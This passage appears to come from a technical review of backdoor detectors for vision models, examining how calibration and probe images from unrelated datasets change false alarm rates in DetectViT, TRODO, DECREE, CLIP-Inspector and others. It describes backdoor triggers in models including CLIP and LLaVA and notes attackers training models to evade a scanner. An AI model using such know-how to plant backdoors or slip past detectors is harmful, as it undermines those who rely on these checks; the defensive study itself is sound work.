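where $\bar E^{(\ell)}$ is the mean entropy in the layer.

In a layer with two heads and four patches, if both heads attend only to the top-left patch, their similarity is 1, both entropies are 0 and the variance is 0. If one head attends only to that patch and the other weights all four equally, the similarity drops to 0.5, the entropies are 0 and 1.39, and the variance rises to 0.48.

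The calibration images enter only after this. DetectViT computes both scores for each of $M$ presumed-clean images, takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each score, and sets

$$\tau_{\text{cons}}=\mu_{\text{cons}}+3\sigma_{\text{cons}},\qquad \tau_{\text{var}}=\mu_{\text{var}}+3\sigma_{\text{var}} .$$

It flags a new picture if either score exceeds its threshold.

Huang and colleagues give the expected false positive rate as less than 0.15%, which is the 0.135% for a single normally distributed score, rounded up. But either of the detector's two scores can trigger a false alarm, so the rate can be up to 0.27% even if the calibration images match the deployment distribution perfectly. The real rate is likely to be close to that limit, because the two scores rarely flag the same clean picture. In one test, the consistency score used alone flagged 4.22% of clean pictures,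 the entropy variance score used alone flagged 1.76%, and the two together flagged 5.94%, almost exactly the sum.

The either-score rule is worth its extra false alarms because the defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect. The consistency score alone detected every attack by BadCLIP, a patch-based backdoor, with a false positive rate of 0.02%, but none by BadVision, which uses a blended trigger. The entropy variance score detected 96% of the BadVision attacks.

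### Seven image sets and four attacks

The swap experiment used four backdoored models, and 5% of the test pictures for each carried the trigger. BadViT puts a patch in the top-left corner, and its test pictures came from Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects and animals. TrojViT places several patches at positions chosen using the model's attention, and its test pictures came from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. BadCLIP attacks CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and its test pictures came from ImageNet. BadVision tampers with the vision component of LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes pictures in words, so that the captions mention a plane. Its test pictures came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

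The table shows the FPR for each calibration source, using 128 images from each. TPR was 100% for BadViT and BadCLIP with every source, and is shown in brackets for the other two attacks.

| Calibration images | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 1.58% | 5.94% (90.8%) | 0.17% | 3.00% (96%) |
| Food101 (dishes) | 9.39% | 11.81% (92.6%) | 8.52% | 2.95% (96%) |
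| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cats and dogs) | 2.94% | 5.78% (91.2%) | 6.91% | 3.26% (96%) |
| Places365 (scenes) | 3.75% | 6.47% (91.2%) | 6.34% | 0.32% (92%) |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 2.92% | 9.78% (89.2%) | 6.92% | 5.16% (97%) |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 3.80% | 3.66% (89.2%) | 5.63% | 5.84% (97%) |
| PASCAL VOC (everyday objects in scenes) | 1.92% | 13.73% (93.0%) | 2.65% | 0.16% (91%) |

Only two of the 28 combinations stay within the 0.27% that the rule allows. The median FPR is about 4.5%, some seventeen times that limit. If a single normally distributed score caused all the false alarms, the 8.52% for Food101 on BadCLIP would put its threshold only 1.4 standard deviations above the clean mean instead of three. A calibration set with the right mean but half the right spread would put it at 1.5. Close-ups of dishes may vary less than ImageNet pictures, but Huang and colleagues do not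 report the calibration scores needed to check this.

Detection held up because triggered pictures scored so far above clean ones. In the layer where the difference was clearest, the average similarity between heads was 0.998 on BadCLIP's triggered pictures and 0.878 on clean ones. A threshold can move a long way within that gap without missing an attack. The gap was much smaller for TrojViT, with averages of 0.982 and 0.932, and the choice of calibration images affected detection as well as false alarms. The BadVision test had only 100 triggered pictures, so its TPR range of 91% to 97% is a difference of six pictures.

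No source was best for every attack. PASCAL VOC produced both the lowest FPR in the table, on BadVision, and the highest, on TrojViT. Its low rate on BadVision makes sense because its cluttered everyday scenes look much like COCO's, and Places365, another set of whole scenes, came second. But similar subject matter doesn't reliably lead to a low FPR. STL-10 takes its pictures from ImageNet, yet on BadCLIP, which was tested on ImageNet, its FPR was forty times that of iNaturalist. STL-10 has only ten classes and its pictures are small, and either could affect attention more than the subject does.

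With two thresholds, a poor calibration source can also catch fewer attacks while raising more false alarms, as STL-10 did on TrojViT compared with the pet photographs. A single threshold on one score could not do this, because moving it shifts both rates in the same direction. With two, a source may set one threshold too high and the other too low. Huang and colleagues leave AUROC out of the swap because, they argue, calibration affects only the thresholds. That is true for each score by itself, but a single ranking based on both scores needs a common scale. If the calibration mean and standard deviation set that scale, changing the images can also change the ranking and therefore the AUROC.

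Further tests with iNaturalist suggest that the FPR depends more on the model and its clean pictures than on the attack. An optimised blended trigger on CLIP, tested on ImageNet like BadCLIP, had an FPR of 0.64%. Two other attacks tested on Tiny ImageNet had FPRs of 6.52% and 7.11%, close to TrojViT's 5.94%. Two more tests, similar to the traffic-sign buyer's case, used iNaturalist's plant and animal photographs to set the thresholds for a model that classifies German traffic signs. DetectViT caught 99.4% of one attack and 95.6% of the other, but it also flagged about one clean sign in twenty, with FPRs of 5.33% and 4.42%.

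### What matched images would have done

The swap did not include calibration images from the same source as the clean test pictures, so the results show how much the seven substitutes differ from each other but not how much worse any of them performs than matched data. An appendix partly fills this gap. To check that clean scores are roughly normal, Huang and colleagues counted how many clean test scores fell within three standard deviations of their own mean, which amounts to calibrating on a very large matched sample. The share outside that range is therefore an upper limit on the FPR that matched calibration would give for the same score.

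| Attack | Score | Matched calibration, at most | iNaturalist calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Consistency | 0.21% | 0.54% |
| TrojViT | Consistency | 0.91% | 4.22% |
| BadCLIP | Consistency | 0.39% | 0.02% |
| BadVision | Entropy variance | 0.32% | 3.00% |

By this measure, the substitute raised the FPR by a factor of at least 2.6 on BadViT, 4.6 on TrojViT and 9 on BadVision. On BadCLIP, it may have set a higher threshold than matched data would have, but this did no harm because every attack still exceeded the threshold. The comparison covers only one score for each attack, so the effect on the full detector is unknown.

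Sampling error probably explains little of the excess. For normally distributed scores, a threshold estimated from 128 images has a standard error of about 0.2 standard deviations. Even a threshold two standard errors too low would give an FPR of only about 0.5% for one score.

Huang and colleagues also tried using the 99th percentile of the calibration scores as the threshold, which does not assume that scores are normally distributed. With one such threshold for each score, the target FPR is at most 2%. With iNaturalist calibration images, the actual rates were 4.29% on BadViT, 5.14% on TrojViT, 0.52% on BadCLIP and 6.32% on BadVision. The rate exceeded the target on three of the four attacks, which again suggests a mismatch between the iNaturalist images and the test images, although the 99th percentile of 128 images is noisy because it depends on only the highest one or two scores.

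The default source, iNaturalist, also makes the detector look better than the other sources would. It has the lowest average FPR of the seven, 2.7% against 8.2% for Food101, and the paper uses it when comparing the detector with others. Huang and colleagues give no reason for choosing it, and a defender with no labelled clean traffic could not have known that it would do better than Food101.

### What more calibration images can fix

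The swap experiment also compared calibration sets of 64 and 128 images. The larger sets lowered the FPR in 24 of the 28 combinations, and the average FPR fell from 6.9% to 5.0%. The drop was larger on TrojViT, from 20.33% to 11.81% with Food101 and from 13.82% to 5.94% with iNaturalist.

As the theory predicts, a bigger sample does not remove a mismatch. On BadCLIP, Food101 gave an FPR of 7.52% with 64 images and 8.52% with 128, so there is little reason to think that a thousand Food101 images would help. The general fall in the FPR with larger samples may be due to a few clean images with very high scores. Small samples often miss these images and underestimate the standard deviation, which puts the threshold too low.

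In a separate test, Huang and colleagues drew ten random calibration sets at each of several sizes. They found that DetectViT worked well with 16 images and that the variation between draws was negligible with 32 or 64. Such small variation is hard to reconcile with the fall from 13.82% to 5.94% on TrojViT, unless the average over draws fell by a similar amount. The swap results appear to come from one draw per source and size, so a difference of one or two percentage points between sources could be chance.

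### From false positive rates to false alarms

Whether an FPR of 8.52% is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. If a share $b$ of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{b\,\mathrm{TPR}}{b\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-b)\,\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

The BadCLIP test had 2,500 triggered pictures and 47,500 clean ones. DetectViT caught all 2,500 triggered pictures with each of the seven sources of calibration images. When calibrated on iNaturalist, it also flagged about 81 clean pictures, so 97% of its alarms were correct. With Food101, it flagged about 4,050 clean pictures, and only 38% of its alarms were correct. False alarms outnumbered correct ones for five of the seven sources.

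An attack rate of 5% is convenient for an experiment but very high for most services. The next table uses the same BadCLIP error rates and changes only the attack rate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Genuine alarms, iNaturalist (FPR 0.17%) | Genuine alarms, PASCAL VOC (FPR 2.65%) | Genuine alarms, Food101 (FPR 8.52%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 67% | 38% |
| 1% | 86% | 28% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
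| 0.01% | 5.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that logs a million events a day, about twenty of which belong to intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusive event, it would need an FPR of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At an FPR of 0.1%, only about 2% would be. The TPR matters far less, since reducing it from 100% to 70% at an FPR of 0.001% only cuts the share of genuine alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong.

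Axelsson also doubted the low false alarm rates in an earlier evaluation of intrusion detectors, because the developers had trained their systems on data very similar to the test data. The same doubt applies to a backdoor detector calibrated and tested on images from one dataset. DetectViT's swap avoids that problem, which is one reason its higher FPRs are informative.

### Comparison with other detectors

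Huang and colleagues ran five other input detectors on the same attacks. TeCo checks how consistently a model's predictions respond to corruptions such as blur, SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values, and PatchProcessing drops or shuffles patches. All three rely on changes in the predicted label, so they do not apply to captioning models. DeDe trains a decoder on auxiliary images, and BackdoorIDS masks an image step by step and uses no reference data. Each cell gives the TPR followed by the FPR, and the last row uses, for each attack, the calibration source with the highest FPR.

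| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78.0% / 61.9% | 55.0% / 51.8% | 99.2% / 39.5% | – |
| SCALE-UP | 88.7% / 30.7% | 85.0% / 42.0% | 91.8% / 65.0% | – |
| PatchProcessing | 90.6% / 18.4% | 87.6% / 21.4% | 87.0% / 26.8% | – |
| DeDe | 64.0% / 23.3% | 50.2% / 25.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% | 7.0% / 29.7% |
| BackdoorIDS | 80.8% / 9.7% | 5.0% / 10.8% | 93.2% / 16.9% | 96.0% / 16.0% |
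| DetectViT, iNaturalist | 100% / 1.6% | 90.8% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.2% | 96.0% / 3.0% |
| DetectViT, worst of seven sources | 100% / 9.4% | 93.0% / 13.7% | 100% / 8.5% | 97.0% / 5.8% |

Even with its worst source of calibration images, DetectViT raised fewer false alarms than any other detector on three of the attacks. On TrojViT, BackdoorIDS raised fewer false alarms but missed 95% of the backdoored inputs. TrojViT plants its backdoor in the final classifier and does not change the part of the model that BackdoorIDS and DeDe examine. In these tests, a good detection score with poor calibration images therefore did better than weaker scores, though none of the attackers had tried to evade DetectViT.

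The baseline figures change with the set-up, so they deserve some caution. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, reported an FPR of 25.8% for their method on BadCLIP, but the same group's later DetectViT comparison gives 16.9%. TeCo's AUROC on BadCLIP is 0.89 in the DetectViT comparison but 0.44 in *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024), possibly because the two tests used different image encoders.

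*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* also describes a more fragile threshold than DetectViT's. Its detector flags images that score below a threshold, which is the lowest score among a small set of clean validation images. If those images were unrelated to the incoming images, one with an unusually low score could lower the threshold enough to let most attacks through.

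### When the auxiliary images also shape the score

Reference data has more influence in *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024), the decoder-based method in the table. DeDe is designed for image encoders, which turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A backdoored encoder might give a picture of a cat that contains the trigger an embedding typical of aeroplanes. The defender trains a decoder to rebuild pictures from their embeddings and a few visible patches. When the decoder receives the cat's patches with the aeroplane-like embedding, it rebuilds the picture badly, and the squared error is the detection score.

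The auxiliary images train the decoder and also set the threshold, which is 1.5 times the average training error. The factor of 1.5 is not derived from a target FPR. The decoder receives about 10% of each picture in training but only about 1% in testing, so errors on clean pictures are likely to rise even when the auxiliary images match the test data.

Hou and colleagues compared ID and OOD data directly, which DetectViT's swap did not do. They trained the decoder on STL-10 as the OOD data. As the ID data, they used CIFAR-10 for three attacks on smaller encoders and ImageNet for two attacks on CLIP. ImageNet is only partly ID here, because the attackers used it to plant the backdoors in models first trained on other pictures. The table gives the AUROC on 10,000 test pictures, with either half or 1% of them triggered.

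| Attack | ID, half triggered | OOD, half triggered | ID, 1% triggered | OOD, 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.853 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| CLIP Backdoor | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.903 | 0.936 |

For most attacks, the substitute made little difference. The exception is BadCLIP, where OOD training cut the AUROC by 0.127 in one test and raised it by 0.033 in the other. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of attacks, so the two OOD results should agree. They differ by 0.138, far more than the sampling error of about 0.02 with 100 triggered pictures in the smaller group. Something else must have differed between the tests, perhaps the decoder's training, so we can't confidently attribute the loss on BadCLIP to OOD data.

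The experiment is also weak evidence about calibration transfer. When half the pictures were triggered, the FPR was almost exactly 100% minus the TPR in most cases, for example an FPR of 6.9% with a TPR of 93.1%. This happens when someone chooses the threshold that makes the false positive and false negative rates equal, which requires labelled attacks that a defender would not have.

STL-10 shares nearly all its classes with CIFAR-10, so the comparison mostly tests near-OOD data. Huang and colleagues argue in their BackdoorIDS paper that DeDe depends heavily on how closely the auxiliary images resemble the encoder's training data. When they trained DeDe on STL-10, it caught only 7% of BadVision attacks, but they did not repeat the test with in-distribution images. They also suggest that complex images such as COCO's are harder to reconstruct, which could explain the failure equally well.

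## Scanning models with unrelated images

DetectViT uses unrelated images only to set its thresholds. A model scanner can instead use them as probe inputs. This can work because many triggers take effect in any image that contains them, even one that belongs to none of the model's classes. But in tests of one such scanner, the choice of unrelated images changed accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

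*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) gave an early sign that the starting image need not match the training data. Its scanner looks for changes to an image that strongly activate the model's neurons. In backdoored models, these changes revealed the shape of the trigger whether the search started from a clean validation image or from random noise. In clean models, the changes looked like noise.

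### Blind spots

Mirzaei and colleagues presented their scanner, TRODO, at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. A classifier usually has little confidence in any answer when it receives a picture from outside its classes. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a backdoor distorts the model's decision boundaries and creates "blind spots", where the model confidently assigns such a picture to one of its classes. When they first checked this by adding the attackers' real triggers to unrelated pictures, including random noise, the backdoored models became much more confident than clean ones. A defender doesn't have the trigger, so TRODO searches for a small change to the picture that has a similar effect.

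Let $c_f(x)$ be the highest probability that model $f$ gives to any class for picture $x$. TRODO starts with $n$ foreign pictures. It makes them by warping, rotating, and cutting and pasting parts of other images. For each picture $x_i$, it then looks for a version $x_i^*$ that raises the model's confidence as far as possible without moving further than $\varepsilon$ from the original. It does this in ten steps of projected gradient descent. Each step nudges every pixel value in the direction that increases $c_f$, then pulls the picture back if it has moved too far. The model's score is the average rise in confidence:

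$$S(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_f(x_i^*)-c_f(x_i)\big].$$

Suppose a clean ten-class model and a backdoored one both start with a confidence of 0.12 on a scrambled plant photograph. If the search raises the clean model's confidence to 0.45 and the backdoored model's to 0.90, the photograph contributes 0.33 to the clean model's average increase and 0.78 to the backdoored model's.

To set the limit $\varepsilon$, the defender trains a surrogate, a clean model with the same architecture as the suspect model, on the substitute dataset. The defender then chooses the smallest $\varepsilon$ that raises the surrogate's average confidence on the foreign pictures to 0.5. Mirzaei and colleagues also use the surrogate to set the alarm threshold. They convert its rise in confidence on each picture to $-\ln(1-\text{rise})$, fit a normal distribution to these scores, and take the value that the largest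 of 50 such scores would exceed only 5% of the time. For a ResNet-18 with Tiny ImageNet as the substitute, the threshold is 1.15, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.68. They presumably convert the suspect model's average rise in the same way, since an unconverted rise can't exceed 1.

The 5% in this calculation describes how scores vary between pictures in one clean model, so it is not a target FPR for the scanner. False alarms depend on how average scores vary between clean models, and a single surrogate gives no information about that variation. The same substitute data also supplies the probes, trains the comparison model and sets the threshold.

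### What the two theorems show

Mirzaei and colleagues support the idea with two theorems about adversarial risk, the average amount by which a small change to the input can raise a model's output $h$. For changes no larger than $a$, it is

$$R_a(h)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le a}h(x+\delta)-h(x)\Big]\approx a\,\mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla h(x)\| ,$$

where the approximation improves as $a$ shrinks.

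The first theorem concerns data that differs from the training distribution in a restricted way. All its moments of one order (its means, for example) shift by the same amount $s$, and all the others stay the same. For such data,

$$R_a(h)\ge a\,\big(A|s|-B\big),$$

where $A$ depends on the derivatives of $h$, and $B$ is the size of its average gradient on the original data. If $A$ is not zero, the lower bound grows in proportion to the shift. The second theorem adds a backdoor. It covers linear models and an approximation to networks with two layers, trained by least squares on labels without noise. If an attacker adds $m$ poisoned examples with trigger $t$ to $n$ clean ones, the adversarial risk on ordinary data grows at least in proportion to $\frac{m}{n}\|t\|$ when $n$ is large.

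These results make TRODO's signal plausible but fall well short of guaranteeing it. The first theorem applies to clean and backdoored models alike, and its bound keeps growing as the data moves further from the training data, so it does not explain why near-OOD images should be better probes than far-OOD ones. The second theorem compares levels of poisoning on training-like data, not on unrelated images. Both theorems give lower bounds, but a scanner also needs the signal from clean models to stay below some limit. The experiments show little of the growth that the second theorem might suggest. Raising the share of poisoned training data from 1% to 10% increased TRODO's accuracy only from 88.8% to 90.7%, with a peak of 91.6% at 5%.

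### Accuracy with and without in-distribution images

The main test covered five image datasets and two kinds of backdoor. An all-to-one backdoor makes the model assign every picture containing the trigger to a single class, while in an all-to-all backdoor the assigned class depends on the picture's true class. For each combination of dataset and backdoor type, Mirzaei and colleagues scanned 160 clean ResNet-18 models and 160 backdoored ones, made with eight attacks. They ran the scanner with distorted ID images and again, as TRODO-Zero, with distorted images from Tiny ImageNet. They repeated the test on adversarially trained models. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its inputs, and it could hide the signals that many scanners use.

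The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. MM-BD, the scanner by Wang and colleagues that needs no clean samples, is a useful comparison.

| Scanner | Images | All-to-one | All-to-one, adversarially trained | All-to-all | All-to-all, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO | Distorted ID | 90.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| TRODO-Zero | Distorted Tiny ImageNet | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
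| MM-BD | None | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |

Replacing the ID images lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on all-to-one backdoors and 8.3 points on all-to-all ones. The drop was similar for two other architectures. On one of them, a vision transformer, accuracy on all-to-one backdoors fell from 82.8% to 73.7%. On normally trained models with all-to-one backdoors, TRODO-Zero did no better than MM-BD, which used no images. It did better than MM-BD on all-to-all backdoors and on adversarially trained models.

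The comparison with other scanners deserves some caution. Half the models were clean, so a scanner that never raised an alarm would score 50%. Neural Cleanse, an older scanner that searches for an unusually small trigger for each class, scored only 23.1% on all-to-all backdoors. To score that low, it must have flagged at least 54% of the clean models, even if it missed every backdoor. Mirzaei and colleagues had set it up for an FPR of 5%, so something went badly wrong with its calibration or with the test.

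Accuracy also doesn't show how errors are split between false alarms and missed backdoors. If the two error rates are equal and one model in a hundred has a backdoor, about 9% of alarms are genuine at 90.7% accuracy, compared with fewer than 4% at 79.4% accuracy.

Using more unrelated images did not make up for the lack of in-distribution ones. TRODO-Zero normally uses 1% of Tiny ImageNet, or about 1,000 images. With a tenth as many, its average accuracy on all-to-one backdoors was only about two points lower.

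On TrojAI models, which came with benign example images, TRODO's accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 86.2% in five early rounds but was only 61.3% in round 11. One possible reason is that TrojAI's test team trained many models to ignore the trigger on some classes. A trigger that works only on stop signs may have no effect on a scrambled photograph, leaving no blind spot for TRODO to find. TRODO's accuracy also fell, to 75.9% on all-to-all backdoors, when attackers trained their models to evade it.

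TRODO is also sensitive to the confidence level used to choose $\varepsilon$, which is 0.5 by default. Raising it to 0.6 cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 models from 91.0% to 81.0%, but raising it to 0.7 gave 87.5%. The default was the best of seven values on four of the five datasets, but a defender would need a collection of labelled backdoored models to discover this.

### Near and far probes

Mirzaei and colleagues also compared four substitute datasets, and measured how far each one was from the training data with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To calculate it, one passes both sets of images through Inception, a standard image classifier, and records the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its internal features for each set. The distance is

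$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

which is 0 when the two means and the two covariance matrices agree. Researchers normally use FID to judge how realistic generated images look.

The table has a column for each substitute, and each cell gives TRODO's accuracy, followed by the FID in brackets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and PubFig contains faces of public figures. Among the substitutes, Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

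| Models trained on | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.6% (67) | 92.3% (118) | 70.9% (134) | 91.2% (108) |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% (145) | 82.6% (92) | 96.8% (76) | 91.0% (72) |
| GTSRB | 80.4% (156) | 84.3% (105) | 95.2% (86) | 96.6% (84) |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% (138) | 74.3% (124) | 82.0% (91) | 86.7% (79) |
| PubFig | 72.1% (120) | 73.2% (137) | 85.4% (89) | 88.1% (96) |

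Images closer to a model's training data generally made better probes. STL-10 gave the best result for CIFAR-10 models and by far the worst for MNIST models, while Fashion-MNIST did the reverse. However, STL-10 beat Tiny ImageNet by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 models despite being slightly further away, perhaps because it shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. SVHN also beat the closer Tiny ImageNet on MNIST models, and there were two more such reversals on PubFig models. These last three gaps are under three points and could be due to chance, with 320 models per test.

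The general appearance of the images seems to matter more than their subject. Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, worked slightly better for probing a digit classifier than SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, with a single pale object on a black background, and its FID from MNIST is little more than half that of SVHN.

FID is of limited use for choosing probes in practice. Calculating it requires images from the training distribution, and a defender who has those can distort them and run the better version of TRODO. Similar FIDs can also come with very different accuracies. SVHN worked well on MNIST models at an FID of 118, but Fashion-MNIST worked badly on PubFig models at 120. A defender who knows little about the training data might do best with a large, varied collection such as Tiny ImageNet, which was never more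 than six points behind the best substitute. Each of the other three fell at least 13 points behind on some type of model.

The Tiny ImageNet column casts doubt on the table. According to Mirzaei and colleagues, each substitute supplied both the probes and the settings. With Tiny ImageNet, that should reproduce TRODO-Zero's result of 82.7% for CIFAR-10 models. The table gives 91.0% instead, and all five of its Tiny ImageNet figures are identical to the main results with distorted ID images. This could mean that the probes were always distorted ID images, and only $\varepsilon$ and the threshold came from the substitute. But those settings hardly changed across the four substitutes. The ResNet-18 threshold corresponds to a rise in confidence of between 0.68 and 0.69, and $\varepsilon$ varies by about 3%, which is unlikely to account for a drop from 96.8% to 78.7%. The table is therefore reasonable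 evidence that the choice of probe matters, but weaker evidence for any particular accuracy. A later scanner from the same group, DISTIL by Mirzaei (2025), avoids the choice by generating candidate triggers without any clean images.

### Reconstructing triggers from other people's pictures

A scanner can use unrelated pictures to reconstruct the trigger itself instead of measuring a rise in confidence. The method by Xiang and colleagues needed clean images from every class to do this, but the defender doesn't need them if the trigger works on any picture.

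Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, did so for image encoders, which have no classes to search through. Their scanner, DECREE, relies on a backdoored encoder giving nearly the same embedding to every picture that contains the trigger. In one example, the embeddings of clean CIFAR-10 images had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 in a backdoored encoder, and adding the trigger raised it to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

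DECREE searches for the smallest patch that makes all the defender's pictures look alike to the encoder $E$. Let $m$ be a mask that gives the share of each pixel to replace, and let $t$ be the replacement pattern. The search solves

$$\min_{m,t}\|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(E(x_p'),E(x_q')\big)>0.99,$$

where $x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,t$ is a picture with the patch on it. DECREE reports a backdoor if the patch amounts to less than a tenth of the largest possible picture, as measured by the sum of pixel values.

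With this one threshold, DECREE flagged two of 111 clean encoders and missed three of 333 backdoored ones. Most of these tests used a small part of the encoder's own training data. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues scanned CIFAR-10 encoders with STL-10 pictures, and the patches for clean and backdoored encoders still differed clearly in size. They conclude that the defender's choice of data does not matter, but this test is too narrow to show that because STL-10 is very similar to CIFAR-10. They also count their scans of CLIP encoders as tests without training data, since CLIP's training set is private. But they had fine-tuned those encoders on ImageNet, so ImageNet pictures would not have been entirely new to the encoders.

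Far-OOD pictures could cause false alarms because DECREE needs pictures that a clean encoder places far apart. If an encoder trained on photographs gives all handwritten digits similar embeddings, a small patch may be enough to make them nearly identical even without a backdoor. A defender can check for this by measuring the average similarity of the pictures' embeddings before the search starts.

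The type of trigger may limit DECREE more than the source of the images does. DECREE searches for small patches, and it missed an attack called CTRL, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. The smallest patch it found for CTRL scored about 0.23, and DECREE flags a model only when the score is below 0.1.

### CLIP-Inspector

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of faint trigger. It considers a customer who pays a company to adapt CLIP to a new task by prompt tuning. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's two encoders unchanged and trains only a small extra network, which adjusts the text prompt for each picture. A dishonest company can hide a backdoor in that network, where scanners that examine the encoders won't find it.

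The defender has 1,000 unlabelled pictures from Open Images, a large public collection, none of which shows any of the candidate classes. For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector looks for a single perturbation $\delta$ that makes the model assign all these pictures to $c$. If $l_k(x)$ is the model's score for class $k$ on picture $x$, and $D$ is the set of pictures, the search solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne c}l_k(x+\delta)\Big].$$

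The limit of 4/255 means that no pixel value can change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search takes only 32 steps. CLIP-Inspector then adds the perturbation to other unrelated pictures and measures how many of them the model assigns to $c$. On Caltech-101 models, the trigger reconstructed for one attacker's target class worked on 94.7% of pictures, compared with 7.5% for the same class in a clean model.

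A class is suspicious if its trigger works on many pictures and the search found it easily. CLIP-Inspector combines these two measures into a score for each class, expresses the score in standard deviations from the average over all classes in the model, and reports a backdoor if the highest exceeds 2. The defender needs no clean model because each class is compared with others in the same model, as in the work of Xiang and colleagues. The cut-off looks low, however. If a clean model had 50 independent, normally distributed class scores, the highest would exceed 2 about two times in three. The scanner flagged only one of ten clean models, so clean scores may have a thinner upper tail than this calculation assumes. A further rule may also reduce false alarms, since in one test Jindal and colleagues disregarded a high score because the reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half the pictures.

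The test covered 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 correctly and had an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, another scanner that reconstructs triggers. All three scanners used the same pictures, so the difference comes from how they search for triggers and score the results. Neural Cleanse, for instance, can change pixels much more, so it found a trigger that worked on over 99% of pictures even for a class with no backdoor. Only ten of the models were clean, too few to estimate the FPR precisely. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to above 40%.

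Jindal and colleagues tested only one source of unrelated pictures, Open Images, and compared it with ID pictures on models with a backdoor from the BadCLIP attack. Triggers reconstructed from ID pictures worked 98.6% of the time on average, and those from Open Images 95.3%. The gap was under six points on eight of the ten datasets, but on UCF101, a collection of human actions, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 83.7%. This comparison measures the quality of the reconstructed triggers, not the accuracy of the scanner. Because it leaves out clean models, it can't show whether unrelated pictures cause more false alarms.

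The recommendation to use at least 1,000 pictures also rests on a test that doesn't separate the number of pictures from the number of search steps. The average success rate fell to 89.2% with 500 pictures and to 60% with 100. But CLIP-Inspector goes through the pictures only once, in batches of 32, so fewer pictures also mean fewer steps. With all 1,000 pictures in batches of 64, which gives the same 16 steps as 500 pictures in batches of 32, the success rate was 88.5%. The number of steps may therefore matter more than the number of pictures, and a defender with only a few hundred pictures might get good results by reusing them.

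### A scanner that needs matched images

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* takes the opposite approach to reference images. Its scanner, DistScan, examines object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and name them. Such a model first proposes a large number of candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and then removes duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). DistScan counts the classes of the candidates before that step. It compares their frequencies $B$ with the frequencies $R$ of the same classes in the training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

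$$\mathrm{JS}(B,R)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(B+R).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how one distribution differs from another. A clean model tends to propose each class about as often as that class appeared in training. A backdoor shifts these proportions even when no trigger is present, and DistScan flags the model if the divergence is too large.

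TRODO, DECREE and CLIP-Inspector all change a picture and measure the response, which removes much of the effect of the original content. DistScan instead compares the model's raw output on unchanged pictures with a fixed standard, and anything unusual about the pictures can shift that output just as a backdoor would. A clean street-scene model given photographs of plants might propose few cars because the photographs contain none.

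DistScan therefore matches the format of its pictures to the inputs from which the model learned to classify objects. YOLOv5 processes a picture in one stage and was trained on whole scenes, so DistScan gives it whole scenes. Faster R-CNN first picks out regions and then classifies each one, so DistScan gives it crops that contain a single object. The next table shows average accuracy over three attacks when the format matches and when it does not. Half the models in each test were clean.

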